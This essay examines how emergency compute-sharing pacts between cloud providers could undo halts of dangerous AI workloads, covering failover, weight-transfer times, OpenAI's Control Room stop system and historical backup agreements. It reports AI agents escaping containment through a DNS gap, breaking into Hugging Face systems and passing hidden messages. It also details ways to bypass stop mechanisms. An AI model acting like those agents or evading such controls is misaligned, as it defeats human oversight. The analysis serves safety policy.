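# Emergency compute-sharing pacts and the ability to halt dangerous AI workloads

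## What it means to halt an AI workload, and what a compute-sharing pact is

A compute-sharing pact is a standing agreement among companies that rent out computing power to run each other's customers' work in an emergency, so that the work continues when machines fail. Halting an AI workload means stopping it on purpose, often on machines that are working properly, for instance because a court has forbidden it or the model has begun to do something dangerous. Pacts and halts can interfere with each other, and how much depends mostly on the terms of the pact.

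Suppose provider A rents machines to a company that runs an AI agent on them. A court orders A to stop the model behind the agent, and A's staff stop it. Later that day, a cooling failure takes down half of the same site, triggering a pact that requires A's rival, provider B, to take A's displaced customers. A's systems send B a list of the workloads that are no longer running. The list includes the stopped agent, so B starts it. Nobody at B has defied the court, because the court addressed its order to A. Whether a real pact would let this happen depends on details such as what exactly A stopped, who else holds a copy of the model, and what B must check before accepting a workload.

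### Weights, chips and permissions

A workload is a computing job, and a compute provider is a company that rents out the machines that run it. The largest providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google. The workloads discussed here are mainly training and inference. In training, a developer runs data through a model on large numbers of chips, often for weeks, and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. The developer saves checkpoints along the way so that an interrupted run can resume. In inference, someone runs the finished model to answer users or to act as an agent.

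A model's weights are a file that people can copy, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Stopping the model on A's machines ends the process there but does not delete any copy of the weights.

When A stops a workload, it usually acts through its control plane, the systems that manage accounts, permissions and scheduling, which are separate from the machines that do the work. Staff cancel the job or withdraw the customer's permission to start new ones. B has its own control plane, which has no record of these actions. To restart the workload at B, the customer needs the weights or a checkpoint, the surrounding code, available chips and an account. A customer with a backup outside A already has the weights and the code. A halt at A takes away the chips and the permission to use them, and a pact supplies both.

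### What someone can halt, and who can do it

Halt orders differ in what they cover:

- A job, such as one training run. The customer's other work carries on, and the customer can often submit the same job again unless someone has blocked that too.
- A customer. The provider freezes the account and everything under it stops, harmless or not. This is a suspension, and providers sometimes impose one by mistake.
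- A model. Every copy that the order covers has to stop, in whichever customer's account it runs. The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is the prominent recent example.
- A site. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, give the case of a data centre that authorities shut down because a rogue autonomous AI is running in it.

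Shutting down a site to halt a dangerous workload also takes capacity from customers who have done nothing wrong. They have as good a claim on B's help as they would after a fire. B therefore has to decide workload by workload what to accept, rather than taking everyone after an outage and no one after a halt.

It also matters which activity has to stop. Barnett and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute separate restrictions on training, inference and post-training (further training that adjusts a model after its initial training). They point out that if a dangerous model already exists, rules on training matter less and governments have to deal with inference. Inference is probably also the harder case for a pact, because running one copy of a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it did, so a receiving provider could fit it into modest spare capacity.

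Four main parties could order a halt, each with limited reach. A developer can end its own jobs and close the service through which users reach its model, but it can't stop copies run by others who hold the weights. A provider can stop any workload on its own machines, but not on a rival's. A court can bind the parties before it, within its jurisdiction. A government can sometimes direct several providers at once, but its powers are weaker outside its borders, and a provider may fight the order. Microsoft promised in April 2025 to "promptly and vigorously contest" any government's order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. A year later, *One year on*, by two Microsoft executives (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026), reported that this promise was now legally binding in contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. A pact would therefore have to cover disputed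 orders, where provider A has cut off a customer but is challenging the order in court.

### Second accounts, spare regions and pacts

Many large customers can already move their workloads elsewhere because they hold accounts at two or more providers. OpenAI arranged to add Google's cloud to its supply although Microsoft was its major backer, according to the Reuters report in BusinessWorld, *OpenAI to tap Google in unprecedented cloud service deal despite AI rivalry*. AWS and Google have since begun to make using both clouds easier. *In a Reversal, AWS Makes it Easier For AI Customers*, by McLaughlin and Holmes, reports that the two companies announced joint work to help shared customers move data and build applications that run on both clouds. A customer with this arrangement chooses B in advance, signs B's contract and passes any know-your-customer check B makes, which verifies who the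 customer is and who controls it. If A then suspends the customer, B can keep serving it unless an order reaches B too.

Even without a pact, a customer with the money or foresight to keep an account at a second provider can already continue a workload there after the first provider halts it. Any estimate of the harm a pact might do has to start from that baseline. A pact would give backup capacity to customers who never arranged it themselves, and would require provider B to accept them.

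Cloud companies divide their data centres into regions, and most regions into availability zones, which are separate sites close to one another. Moving work between one provider's regions is different because the same company runs both ends and can keep a halt in force. If A has frozen an account, A can keep it frozen in every region. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes customers moving workloads to other Amazon data centres after drone strikes damaged AWS facilities in the Gulf in March 2026 and further drone activity disrupted them weeks later.

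Relying on one company's regions is risky because they can fail together or hold the only copy of some data. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that AWS told customers it could not restore data held only in one damaged zone in the United Arab Emirates, or only in the Bahrain region. In Bahrain, the damage spanned several zones and exceeded what AWS had built its multi-zone services to withstand. Customers can guard against some of this by keeping copies in distant regions, but a software fault that spreads through a provider's whole network is harder to escape without leaving that provider.

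A compute-sharing pact would fill this gap by having rivals provide reserve compute to each other. As of early December 2026, no standing pact of this kind between the largest rivals is publicly known. A private one is possible, but it would be odd to hide it from the customers meant to rely on it.

Rivals rent computing capacity to each other as ordinary business. According to Wccftech's *SpaceX Locks Google Into a $920 Million Per Month Compute Deal*, SpaceX agreed to supply Google with the equivalent of 110,000 Nvidia chips and related components for $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, and either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Under this lease, Google pays for the machines whether or not there is an emergency, and the contract does not entitle it to extra help during one.

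Rivals have also pooled machines in an emergency. The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, whose partners included IBM, AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft (HIT Consultant, 2020), gave researchers studying the virus access to supercomputers. The White House's *National Strategic Computing Reserve Blueprint* (2021) drew on that experience to propose a permanent reserve for national crises. Both arrangements direct capacity to work that a crisis has made urgent, rather than to a competitor's displaced customers.

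The closest existing example of a compute-sharing pact is in Europe. Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, and Bleu, a French joint venture of Capgemini and Orange, are both building services on Microsoft's technology under national control. Under one of two agreements announced in SAP's *Delos Cloud Forms Alliances with Bleu and Microsoft* (2025), Delos and Bleu will help each other in a crisis, and they want to use each other's infrastructure in a military conflict or a large cyberattack, according to ITdaily's *Microsoft Makes a Pact with SAP*. This is close to the definition of a compute-sharing pact, but the two companies are hardly rivals, because they serve different national markets and depend on the same American supplier.

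The agreement with Microsoft lets Delos provide cloud services if a non-European government restricts Microsoft's services for specific European customers, and it gives Delos legal rights to the necessary Microsoft code, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft and SAP sign deal to keep EU cloud running*. A halt order therefore triggers the agreement, which is meant to keep customers running after a government has told their provider to stop. Many Europeans would approve of that purpose because of the American sanctions on the International Criminal Court, after which the chief prosecutor temporarily lost access to a Microsoft email account. Microsoft later said that it had never formally suspended service, according to Techzine's *SAP strengthens European digital resilience with cloud alliances*. Anyone who wants pacts to respect halt orders has to say whose orders count, and this agreement is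 designed to work around those of non-European governments.

It is doubtful that the arrangement would work well. Delos was still under construction when SAP announced the deal, and Bloomberg's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025) describes it as covering Delos's government clients. Arvato Systems is a partner in the Delos project rather than a competitor, but its *National Cloud Providers Announce Increased Cooperation* (2025) warns that moving to Delos would be complex and slow and would not cover all Microsoft services.

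### Telling an outage from a halt

A halt is a decision to stop a workload, and afterwards somebody with at least a claim to authority wants it to stay off. An outage is a loss of capacity that nobody responsible for the service wanted. Microsoft, for example, traced its global outage of November 2026 to a network capacity upgrade and a hidden software bug, and everyone at the company presumably wanted the service back as fast as possible.

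Failover software, which moves a workload to other machines when its own ones fail, can't directly tell a failure from a deliberate halt. Typically, a monitoring program sends the workload a small request every few seconds. If several in a row go unanswered, the program marks the workload as dead, starts a copy elsewhere and directs users to the copy. The workload stops answering whether its chips have lost power or A's staff have stopped it on a court's instruction. Within one company, the control plane can distinguish the two because it has a record that somebody cancelled the job. B has no such record unless A sends it.

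People can also be slow to work out the cause. In February 2026 a cleanup job at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects internet traffic, misread an empty value as an instruction to remove every block of internet addresses that customers had brought to its network. It withdrew about 1,100 of them before engineers stepped in. Haranas cites a finding by the monitoring firm ThousandEyes that customers and service providers might not have recognised Cloudflare as the source. Because a system can issue a command by mistake, a log of commands would not be enough for B, which also needs to hear from A whether a person meant the workload to stop.

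*Outage Chaos*, a post by Mir (2026) for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that losing a vital service through an error can do the same harm as a government-ordered internet shutdown. That is a fair point about the harm, but the cause still matters to a second provider, B, which should start the service as soon as it can after an error. If the service was halted by an order, B should first find out whether the order binds it as well, or whether the danger behind the order would be just as great on its own machines. Mir proposes antitrust law and interoperability requirements, which would loosen the hold of a few large providers. Easier movement between clouds would help all customers, including those whose workloads have been halted.

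### Why people want continuity, and why they want a working halt

The case for continuity rests on harm that outages have already caused. In the November outage, almost all NHS trusts in Britain lost email, and hospitals cancelled some appointments and operations, including caesareans (Breese, 2026, *Microsoft Outage Raises Questions Over UK Control of Critical Digital Infrastructure*). Police forces could not receive online crime reports, and courts cancelled or delayed hearings. Haranas notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were also affected, so a cloud failure can disrupt AI services too.

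*Securing the Stack*, a June 2026 report from the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, calls this concern "continuity of compute", meaning that AI data centres should keep running through both deliberate attacks and accidental failures. It argues that the American government now depends on these data centres. The report counts more than 440 public-sector uses of AI whose outputs are the main basis for decisions with significant effects on citizens or national security, and finds that over half of agencies are adopting AI agents. Yet no federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on a data centre.

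The report recommends more data centres, faster permits for power, federal security standards and critical-infrastructure status, but it does not propose a sharing pact. Its standard for full fault tolerance is to duplicate an entire system, including power, cooling and AI hardware. Providers that backed each other up could hope to save money by building less, but the report says that demand for AI computing outstrips supply, and it puts overall data-centre availability at 1 percent. In a large emergency, B would have few idle machines to offer and would have to displace some of its own customers. The goal of "continuity of compute" applies to data centres as a whole and gives no guidance on a workload that should stay off while those around it restart.

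Barnett and colleagues, who start from the opposite worry, use "halt" mainly to mean a coordinated worldwide stop to dangerous AI development, which is much broader than stopping one workload. They want governments to build the means to do this before they need it. The risks they name are loss of control over AI systems, misuse for weapons or cyberattacks, war between states, and extreme concentration of power. Their appendix on emergency shutdown is closer to the example of providers A and B. They judge that shutting down a rogue system is technically fairly simple while it stays inside data centres, but they are unsure that anyone could do it once the system has spread widely to personal computers. They therefore want strong know-your-customer checks at cloud providers, among other services, to keep such a system from gathering resources. A pact would weaken this safeguard if B waived its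 check to save time during an emergency, when A's staff are also least able to answer questions.

The argument for being able to halt AI workloads rests on scenarios, while people arguing for continuity can cite cancelled operations. I don't think that makes the argument for halting weak, because if a halt has to work the first time it's needed, we can't wait for a record of failures before preparing it.

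Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that halting has drawbacks too, since it delays some of the technology's benefits and greatly extends governments' power over it. A hospital that depends on a halted model loses it just as it would in a power failure. But the hospital needs a working service more than that particular model. B could take over the hospital's records and scheduling, offer it a different model, and leave the halted one off.

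## How fast a job can be stopped and how fast it can restart at another provider

To restart a model that provider A has halted, provider B needs the weights or a checkpoint, code that runs on B's chips, the job's data, credentials, free chips, and the users' traffic. A customer who has prepared for an outage will already have put several of these outside A, where a halt order addressed to A does not apply.

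| What a restart needs | Who controls it | Does a halt at A reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights or a checkpoint | Whoever holds a copy, usually the developer or the customer | Only the copies in A's storage |
| Code for B's chips | The developer or the customer | Not if they keep a copy elsewhere |
| Data | The customer | Only data stored at A |
| Credentials | B for the account; whoever holds the encryption keys for the files | Not the account at B, but any keys kept at A |
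| Free chips | B | No |
| Traffic to the new address | The customer, through its internet address records | Only if A also hosts those records |

Encryption keys can give A more control over a restart at B than the rest of the table suggests. Cloud customers normally encrypt their stored files, and many keep the keys in a service that their provider runs. If A freezes the account and the only key is in A's service, the customer cannot read a backup at B, so the job cannot restart from that backup. An engineer planning for an outage would keep a second key elsewhere, which would also stop A from blocking the restart this way.

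A training set can be much larger than the model, but B wouldn't need all of it to restart a run. For example, a set of 20 trillion tokens (fragments of words) stored at 4 bytes each takes up 80 terabytes (TB). Because a run reads its data gradually, B could begin with the first few hours' worth while the rest arrived. Inference workloads vary a lot in how much data they need. A hospital's service is useless without current patient records, while a harmful agent might need almost nothing beyond the model and its instructions. The workloads people most want to rescue may therefore be harder to move than some of those they want to block.

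### The private link between AWS and Google

On 30 November 2025, about six weeks after a large AWS outage, AWS and Google Cloud announced a private link between their networks. *AWS and Google Cloud collaborate to simplify multicloud networking* (Enns and Kennedy, 2025), written by two of the companies' networking executives, explains that customers previously had to arrange circuits and equipment themselves, which could take weeks or months. They can now order bandwidth through either company's console and get a connection within minutes. The companies encrypt the traffic between their routers and provide fourfold redundancy across separate facilities.

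AWS and Google also published an open specification so that other providers can build compatible links. The AWS service became generally available in April 2026 with Google as the first partner, according to InfoQ's *AWS Interconnect Reaches General Availability with Managed Multicloud and Last-Mile Connectivity* (2026). Oracle's link followed. On 31 August, AWS opened a public preview of its link to Microsoft Azure in four AWS regions: Northern Virginia, Northern California, Sydney and Frankfurt (AWS, 2026).

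Enns and Kennedy give no speed for the Google link. Microsoft promises up to 100 gigabits per second for the Azure link once the service leaves preview. The low end of the range is a free tier of 500 megabits per second, which AWS (2026) introduced in May.

The link carries data between machines that the customer already rents. InfoQ describes it as a Layer 3 connection, which means it passes packets between the customer's private networks at AWS and the other provider. The customer needs an account with both providers and pays both for computers. The "pre-built capacity pools" that a Salesforce executive praises in the announcement are pools of bandwidth. Nothing in the announcement obliges Google to find chips for an AWS customer during an outage, or AWS to find them for a Google customer.

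A compute-sharing pact could use the link as one component, and the link removes a step that used to be slow. A could also cut the link. If AWS froze a customer's account, the customer would presumably lose the AWS end of the link, so any transfer would have to finish before the freeze.

### OpenAI's pause and its 35-second stop

In September 2026 OpenAI took hours to stop one of its own jobs. On 20 September an agent working on a training task found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped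 it by hand.

OpenAI responded with a much broader halt. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and running them with tools, until 1 October while it investigated the cause and added blocks in two independent layers, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved. TechSpot reports that the company planned a new run with more work on alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend). A pact could easily undo such a decision, because training software normally resumes an interrupted run from its latest checkpoint. If a second provider had restarted the job this way, it would have continued training the model OpenAI had abandoned.

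OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November, describes a central system for stopping research jobs and puts the time from a decision to intervene to the end of the model's output at 35 seconds or less. A Chinese account, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how the system works. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if Control Room has marked it as stopped.

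The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the engine caches a recent permission and reuses it for a short while instead of checking again. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. The engine enforces the stop, so it works even if the researchers who wrote the job never gave it a stop function.

Control Room fails closed. If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the engine refuses every request until Control Room is working again. A fault in Control Room can therefore stop all of OpenAI's frontier research. That is tolerable for research, but would be much harder to accept for a hospital that relied on a model for daily work.

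The system covers all of OpenAI's research jobs on frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI's public services run on a separate, more centralised set-up with its own means of taking a model down. A stop like the one for research jobs should stall reinforcement learning, in which the model has to produce answers before the developer's software can grade them. It doesn't seem able to stop a run that only trains a model to predict existing text, which would need a different stop because it doesn't request answers from the model.

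OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, includes Control Room among the safeguards for the research stage. The descriptions of the system in 凤凰网 and 日本時事新聞 don't mention jobs spread over several clouds. In principle the check can work at any provider, because it happens in OpenAI's own engine. If B restarted a stopped job using that engine, the engine would refuse to run it, either because Control Room had the job marked as stopped or because the engine couldn't reach Control Room. But someone could bypass the check by running a copy of the weights with other software.

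Control Room also depends on the developer to use it. It is useful when the developer wants to stop a job, as OpenAI did in September, but it does little to help a court or provider stop a developer that wants to continue.

### How much of a model can cross in 35 seconds

The time in seconds to transfer a model's weights is the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) times the bytes per parameter times 8, divided by the speed of the link in bits per second. A model with one trillion parameters at 2 bytes each has 2 TB of weights, or 16 trillion bits, which take 160 seconds to cross a link running at its full 100 gigabits per second.

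In 35 seconds, about 440 gigabytes (GB) can transfer, which is a little over a fifth of the trillion-parameter model and not much use alone. A model with fewer than about 220 billion parameters would transfer completely in that time. If the trillion-parameter model had already been compressed to half a byte per parameter, with some loss of quality, it would be 500 GB and take 40 seconds, just over the limit.

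Resuming a training run requires more than the weights. A rule of thumb for one common training method is 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weights, 2 for the latest computed adjustments, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weights and two running averages that guide the training. The same model therefore needs 16 TB, which takes about 21 minutes to transfer. A checkpoint is probably smaller, because it can leave out the latest adjustments.

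Disks and other traffic make real transfers slower than this, and many customers will have much slower links. On the free AWS tier, the weights would take almost nine hours and the full training state almost three days.

A 35-second stop is therefore fast enough for the largest models if the transfer starts at the moment of the halt. But over the two and a half hours in the 20 September timeline, a link at 100 gigabits per second could carry about 112 TB, or seven complete training states. (The agent in that incident sent questions through a gap in DNS, a far smaller transfer.) Stopping a model's output also doesn't interrupt a copy in progress, because copying a file doesn't require the model to produce output. A's staff would have to freeze the storage and the link as well.

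These numbers don't matter if B already has a copy of the weights. B then only has to load them from storage into its chips, which takes 100 seconds at 20 GB per second. If B keeps a standby with the weights already loaded, it skips that step too. A developer who sends B a new checkpoint every hour can restart a training run there and lose roughly an hour of work.

Copies made in advance therefore weaken a halt much more than a fast link does, but every customer worried about outages should have them, as the loss of data in the Gulf showed. Making halts easier would not justify forbidding these copies. It is more promising to enforce a halt when provider B decides whether to start the job, provided that B knows about the halt, for instance from a shared halt register.

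### Why failover software can mistake a halt for a fault

Often no person makes that decision, because the customer has left it to failover software. Suppose a service runs at A and has a standby at B with the weights already loaded. With plausible settings, the failover would take this long:

1. The monitoring program sends the service at A a test request, called a health check, every 10 seconds.
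2. Three checks in a row time out or fail, which takes about 30 seconds, and the program treats the service as dead.
3. The program changes the service's address record so that it points to B. Users' computers may go on using the old address for another minute.
4. The replica at B starts answering. If the weights weren't already loaded, it would have to load them first, and a careful engineer would delay the redirect until it had.

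Suppose A halts the model with a system as fast as OpenAI's. The output stops within 35 seconds, the checks fail for another 30 seconds, and the redirect takes up to 60 seconds. Users could be talking to the halted model again a little over two minutes after someone decided to stop it.

The mistake happens at the second step, and only if the health check tests the model itself. A simple check tests only whether the machine accepts a connection. During a stop like OpenAI's, the machine stays on while the model's output ends, so a simple check would probably pass and no failover would follow. A thorough check requests a short answer from the model. Engineers have good reason to prefer it, because a machine can accept connections while the model behind it is broken. However, this check would fail during a halt and trigger the restart, so using it to detect outages better also makes the mistake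 more likely.

A could attach a reason to the refusal. Web servers already send one code when a service is temporarily unavailable (503) and another when they withhold content for legal reasons (451), and B's software could treat a similar signal as an instruction to leave the service off. This would handle many cases with little extra work. It fails when A's machines can't respond at all, for instance because the authorities have shut down the site, so B also needs a way to learn about halts that doesn't depend on the halted machines.

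Conversely, a dangerous event can first look like an ordinary fault. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞 reports that the models wrote files to an internal service for distributing software packages, and that agents that were supposed to be separate used it to leave each other messages. The service became unstable and went down on 4 July, but OpenAI did not begin handling the matter as a security incident until the next day. If failover software had replaced the service in the meantime, the agents might have been able to resume exchanging messages.

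Automation can also cause trouble when a pause ends. In an incident write-up, OpenAI describes how a protective circuit breaker paused some of the scheduling on its machines. Other automated systems kept queuing changes during the pause, based on outdated information. When the breaker was released, all the changes ran at once and took several inference engines out of service, and the disruption lasted about half an hour. The incident involved only one company and no ordered safety halt, but a pact could have the same problem on a larger scale. If B's systems queued restarts while A was unreachable and then ran them from an old list, they would start every workload that A had halted since the list was made.

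### Differing chips and scarce capacity

A restart can also fail because the workload's code was written for a different chip. AWS and Google both rent out Nvidia chips, and each also offers chips of its own design (Trainium at AWS, TPUs at Google). A model's weights move fairly easily from one kind of chip to another because they are only numbers, but the code that runs them efficiently often depends on the chip. A workload that uses Nvidia chips at provider A may need few changes to run on the same chips at provider B, but a move from Trainium to TPUs could take engineers weeks if nobody had prepared for it.

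Even within one company, moving work between machines can go wrong. In another write-up, OpenAI reports that a group of machines serving a GPT-5.2 model to paying users ran short of capacity because it hadn't fully recovered from an earlier reallocation. OpenAI turned away some requests, moved compatible machines over and started more engines. In the process it temporarily assigned incompatible capacity and had to remove it, which caused a second, brief disruption. Paying users saw more errors than usual for about 105 minutes. OpenAI's engineers presumably knew the software and the machines well, whereas staff at B would know much less about a workload that had just arrived from a rival.

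A shortage of free chips at B would hold back halted training runs much more than halted agents. The 2 TB of weights in the earlier example need eleven chips with 192 GB of memory each, so two ordinary eight-chip servers could hold them with some memory left for users' requests. A frontier training run uses many thousands of chips, and B is very unlikely to have that many idle in an emergency.

### Training at several providers at once

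A training run that already spans two providers doesn't need a restart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes between distributed and decentralised training, two ways of spreading a run over distant sites. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates the whole run, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-4.5 in several data centres. In decentralised training, volunteers or small companies contribute machines, and no central organisation coordinates them.

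Both use data parallelism, in which several copies of the model train at the same time on different parts of the data and regularly combine what they have learned. If A hosts one copy and B another, halting A's copy leaves B with a complete model. B loses A's chips and whatever A's copy learned since the last exchange.

That loss can be small even when exchanges are rare. Kryś and colleagues report that newer methods reduce communication between copies, often by as much as a factor of 500, so ordinary internet connections may be fast enough. INTELLECT-1, a model with about 10 billion parameters, was trained on chips on different continents that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Halting one site in such a run would waste at most 38 minutes of that site's work.

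With distributed training, a court or government can still order the organisation that coordinates the run to stop every site. An order to provider A alone would stop only A's share. With decentralised training, there may be nobody to receive the order. Kryś and colleagues describe peer-to-peer designs in which the machines coordinate directly with one another. When a chip fails, the network reorganises itself and continues, and replacement chips get what they need from their peers. The network would respond to a halted chip in the same way, so in effect there is no single control that shuts the network down.

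Kryś and colleagues reported in 2025 that no project had made its training fully decentralised, and that the models from such efforts performed worse than others of similar size. They also expected the large cloud companies to stay ahead, because the new methods reduce communication but not the amount of computing a model needs. If they are right, anyone who wants to halt the most capable models will mostly deal with a few large providers, the companies that a compute-sharing pact would bring together.

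A more immediate problem for those providers is what Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring. Some rules apply only to training runs above a certain amount of computation, so a developer could split a large run into smaller jobs at different providers and stay below the threshold at each. Splitting a run would also make a halt less effective, because A could stop its part without knowing about the others. Providers might be able to detect the split by monitoring how much data a job exchanges and with which addresses, but Kryś and colleagues expect this to be difficult unless providers share information. A pact would at least require A and B to exchange some records about the jobs they hand over. To detect splitting, B would also have to find out what else the customer is running, and where, before accepting a displaced job.

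## Backup agreements between computer centres, and the 2026 strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

By the late 1970s, organisations that ran their own mainframe computers were making compute-sharing pacts, known as reciprocal or mutual aid agreements. Two computer centres with similar machines would promise that if one flooded or burned down, the other would lend it processing time. These agreements cost very little to make, but American government auditors thought most of them had little value, for reasons that also apply to cloud providers.

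### Promises without a guarantee

The General Accounting Office, which audited the American government for Congress, reviewed backup planning at 55 federal activities that depended on computers. *Most Federal Agencies Have Done Little Planning For ADP Disasters* (1980), where ADP stands for automatic data processing, reported that 31 of them had no plan. Another 14 relied entirely on a letter of agreement with another organisation, 8 relied on an oral promise, and 2 had classified plans for war. The auditors did not consider the backup planning adequate at any of the 55.

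Ten of the 14 letters were more than a year old, and staff had tested only two of the agreements in the past year. Some officials said they had no money for tests, or that the partner's computer wasn't available. A partner that can't spare its computer for a planned test is unlikely to have room for a second organisation's work in an emergency.

In GAO's view, the most important defect was that nothing guaranteed the borrower any machine time. A partner that kept its promise would also have less capacity for its own work, so one centre's disaster would put both into an emergency. The auditors had slightly more confidence in an agreement between the Maritime Administration and the Smithsonian Institution, but said only that it "might work". The two had tested it, and it was the only agreement that identified and ranked critical programs.

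Five years later, the National Bureau of Standards published Isaac's *Guide on Selecting ADP Backup Processing Alternatives* (Special Publication 500-134). The guide defines a reciprocal agreement as a signed document in which each party lets the other use its computers during an emergency. Both have to accept running at a reduced level while they share. Isaac warns that the partner may be too busy to take on the extra work, and that these agreements "are usually unenforceable". The guide also sets out requirements for any backup site, and most of them carry over to a pact between home provider A and receiving provider B.

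| Requirement | What Isaac asked for in 1985 | A modern equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | Matching hardware and operating systems, with regular checks for changes at the partner's site | The same chips at B, or code that already runs on B's chips |
| Capacity | A contract that states how much memory, disk space and other equipment the partner will provide | A stated number of chips of a stated type |
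| Testing | Regular tests at the partner's site, building up to full-scale processing | Moving real workloads from A to B before there is an emergency |
| Security | Safeguards that meet the same requirements as those at the home site | Equally good monitoring at B, and an equally good way to stop the workload |
| Contract | Every service in writing, and new signatures from executives at least once a year | Terms for suspended customers that both providers review every year |

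In August 1979, a flood damaged all of the Census Bureau's computers. The Bureau had modified their operating system, so another centre could help only by stopping its own work and handing over an entire computer. GAO reports that no centre could readily do this. The Bureau had to lease commercial machine time, at an estimated cost of more than $1.5 million. An AI developer whose code is tuned for one provider's own chips would have similar difficulty using another provider's machines.

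Isaac also worried that a signed agreement would make people too complacent to ever test it. According to the guide, the arrangement probably won't work without full-scale testing.

The Bureau later became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In its 2010 contingency planning guide, SP 800-34, NIST still accepts reciprocal agreements as one of three ways to get an alternate site, alongside owning one and leasing one. NIST advises caution because each partner must be able to carry the other's work on top of its own. The partners should agree on a single order for restoring both organisations' systems, and their tests should cover the extra load and what data the other partner's staff could see.

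NIST also lists more than twenty subjects that the agreement should address, including what counts as a disaster, who gets priority, how many other clients share the site, and use of the cafeteria. The list does not cover what to do with a system that somebody has stopped on purpose. Partners of that era had little need for such a term, because each organisation usually ran its own work on its own computers and was unlikely to ask its partner to restart a job it had decided to stop. In a cloud pact, however, the customer owns the workload and A owns the machines, and A may have stopped the workload against the customer's wishes.

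### NIST's warning about automatic shutdown

NIST raises the conflict between continuity and halting in another publication, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (800-53), a catalogue of safeguards. One safeguard, IR-4(5), calls for a "configurable capability to automatically disable the system" when it detects security violations that the organisation has defined in advance. Examples include a cyberattack that has compromised the system and a serious software error that could endanger people. NIST asks organisations to consider whether this capability conflicts with their continuity of operations requirements.

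NIST gives the same warning in CP-2, its control on contingency plans. It asks each organisation to decide for itself whether continuing to operate during an incident conflicts with the ability to disable the system automatically.

Suppose a hospital's scheduling software contains an error that could endanger patients, and an automatic safeguard shuts it down. A good backup site will hold an identical copy of the software, including the error. If the failover software responds only to the loss of service, it will start that copy, and the dangerous software will be running again even though the shutdown and the failover both worked as designed.

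Within one organisation, a senior manager can decide in advance which of the two mechanisms takes precedence. NIST also requires incident-handling staff to coordinate with continuity planners. Under a compute-sharing pact, the people who stop a workload would work for A and the people who restart it would work for B, with no common manager.

Two other NIST controls would help. CP-7 requires an alternate processing site to have controls equivalent to those at the primary site, and it includes failover to a cloud provider as one way to arrange such a site. If A can automatically disable a workload, B should therefore be able to do so too. But B would still not know that A had already disabled it. IR-4(8), which requires organisations to share incident information with outside bodies of their choice, could fill this gap. A pact could make this sharing compulsory and name the other providers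 as recipients.

### The strikes on AWS's Gulf data centres

The Gulf strikes of March 2026 show how a large provider moves customers in a real emergency. At about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time on 1 March, "objects" hit a data centre in one of the three availability zones of AWS's United Arab Emirates region and started a fire, according to the AWS notice in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Firefighters shut off the power, including the backup generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to restore it.

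This was both an outage for AWS's customers and a deliberate shutdown by a public authority, which had not yet allowed a restart. If a halt register recorded only that an authority had ordered a site to close, B might have refused every customer at that site, even though the order was prompted by a fire. The register would also need to record whether the order applied to the building or to a particular workload.

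The next day, AWS said that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that another drone had landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it. Chan (2026) reports in *Iran's revenge* that the strikes damaged buildings and disrupted power, and that water from fire suppression caused further damage. AWS advised customers to move to its regions outside the Middle East and to direct their internet traffic away from the UAE and Bahrain.

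Amazon repeated the advice as the damage spread, saying in a later statement on Bahrain that it was helping customers move to "alternate AWS Regions" and that many were already running their applications from other parts of the world. It was not sending them to Microsoft or Google. AWS had a commercial reason to keep its customers, but moving within AWS is also easier because the customer keeps the same account and kinds of service.

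Isaac had similarly suggested in 1985 that two distant sites under the same management might be the best form of backup for an organisation that could afford them, because management's decisions would apply at both. That includes decisions to halt a workload or suspend a customer.

AWS said in September that most customers had re-established their operations in other regions by restoring backups or copying data that was still accessible (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). This is AWS's own account and includes no figures, but it suggests that a provider with regions around the world can handle a regional disaster fairly well without help from its rivals.

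### What stood in the way

Some customers first moved to places that were also in danger. On 2 March, Kong, which makes software that manages connections between programs, was moving services to the two healthy zones in Bahrain (Kong, *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region*, 2026). By 24 March, the networking company Alkira was seeing problems in a second Bahrain zone (Alkira, *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region*, 2026). AWS eventually lost the use of the whole region.

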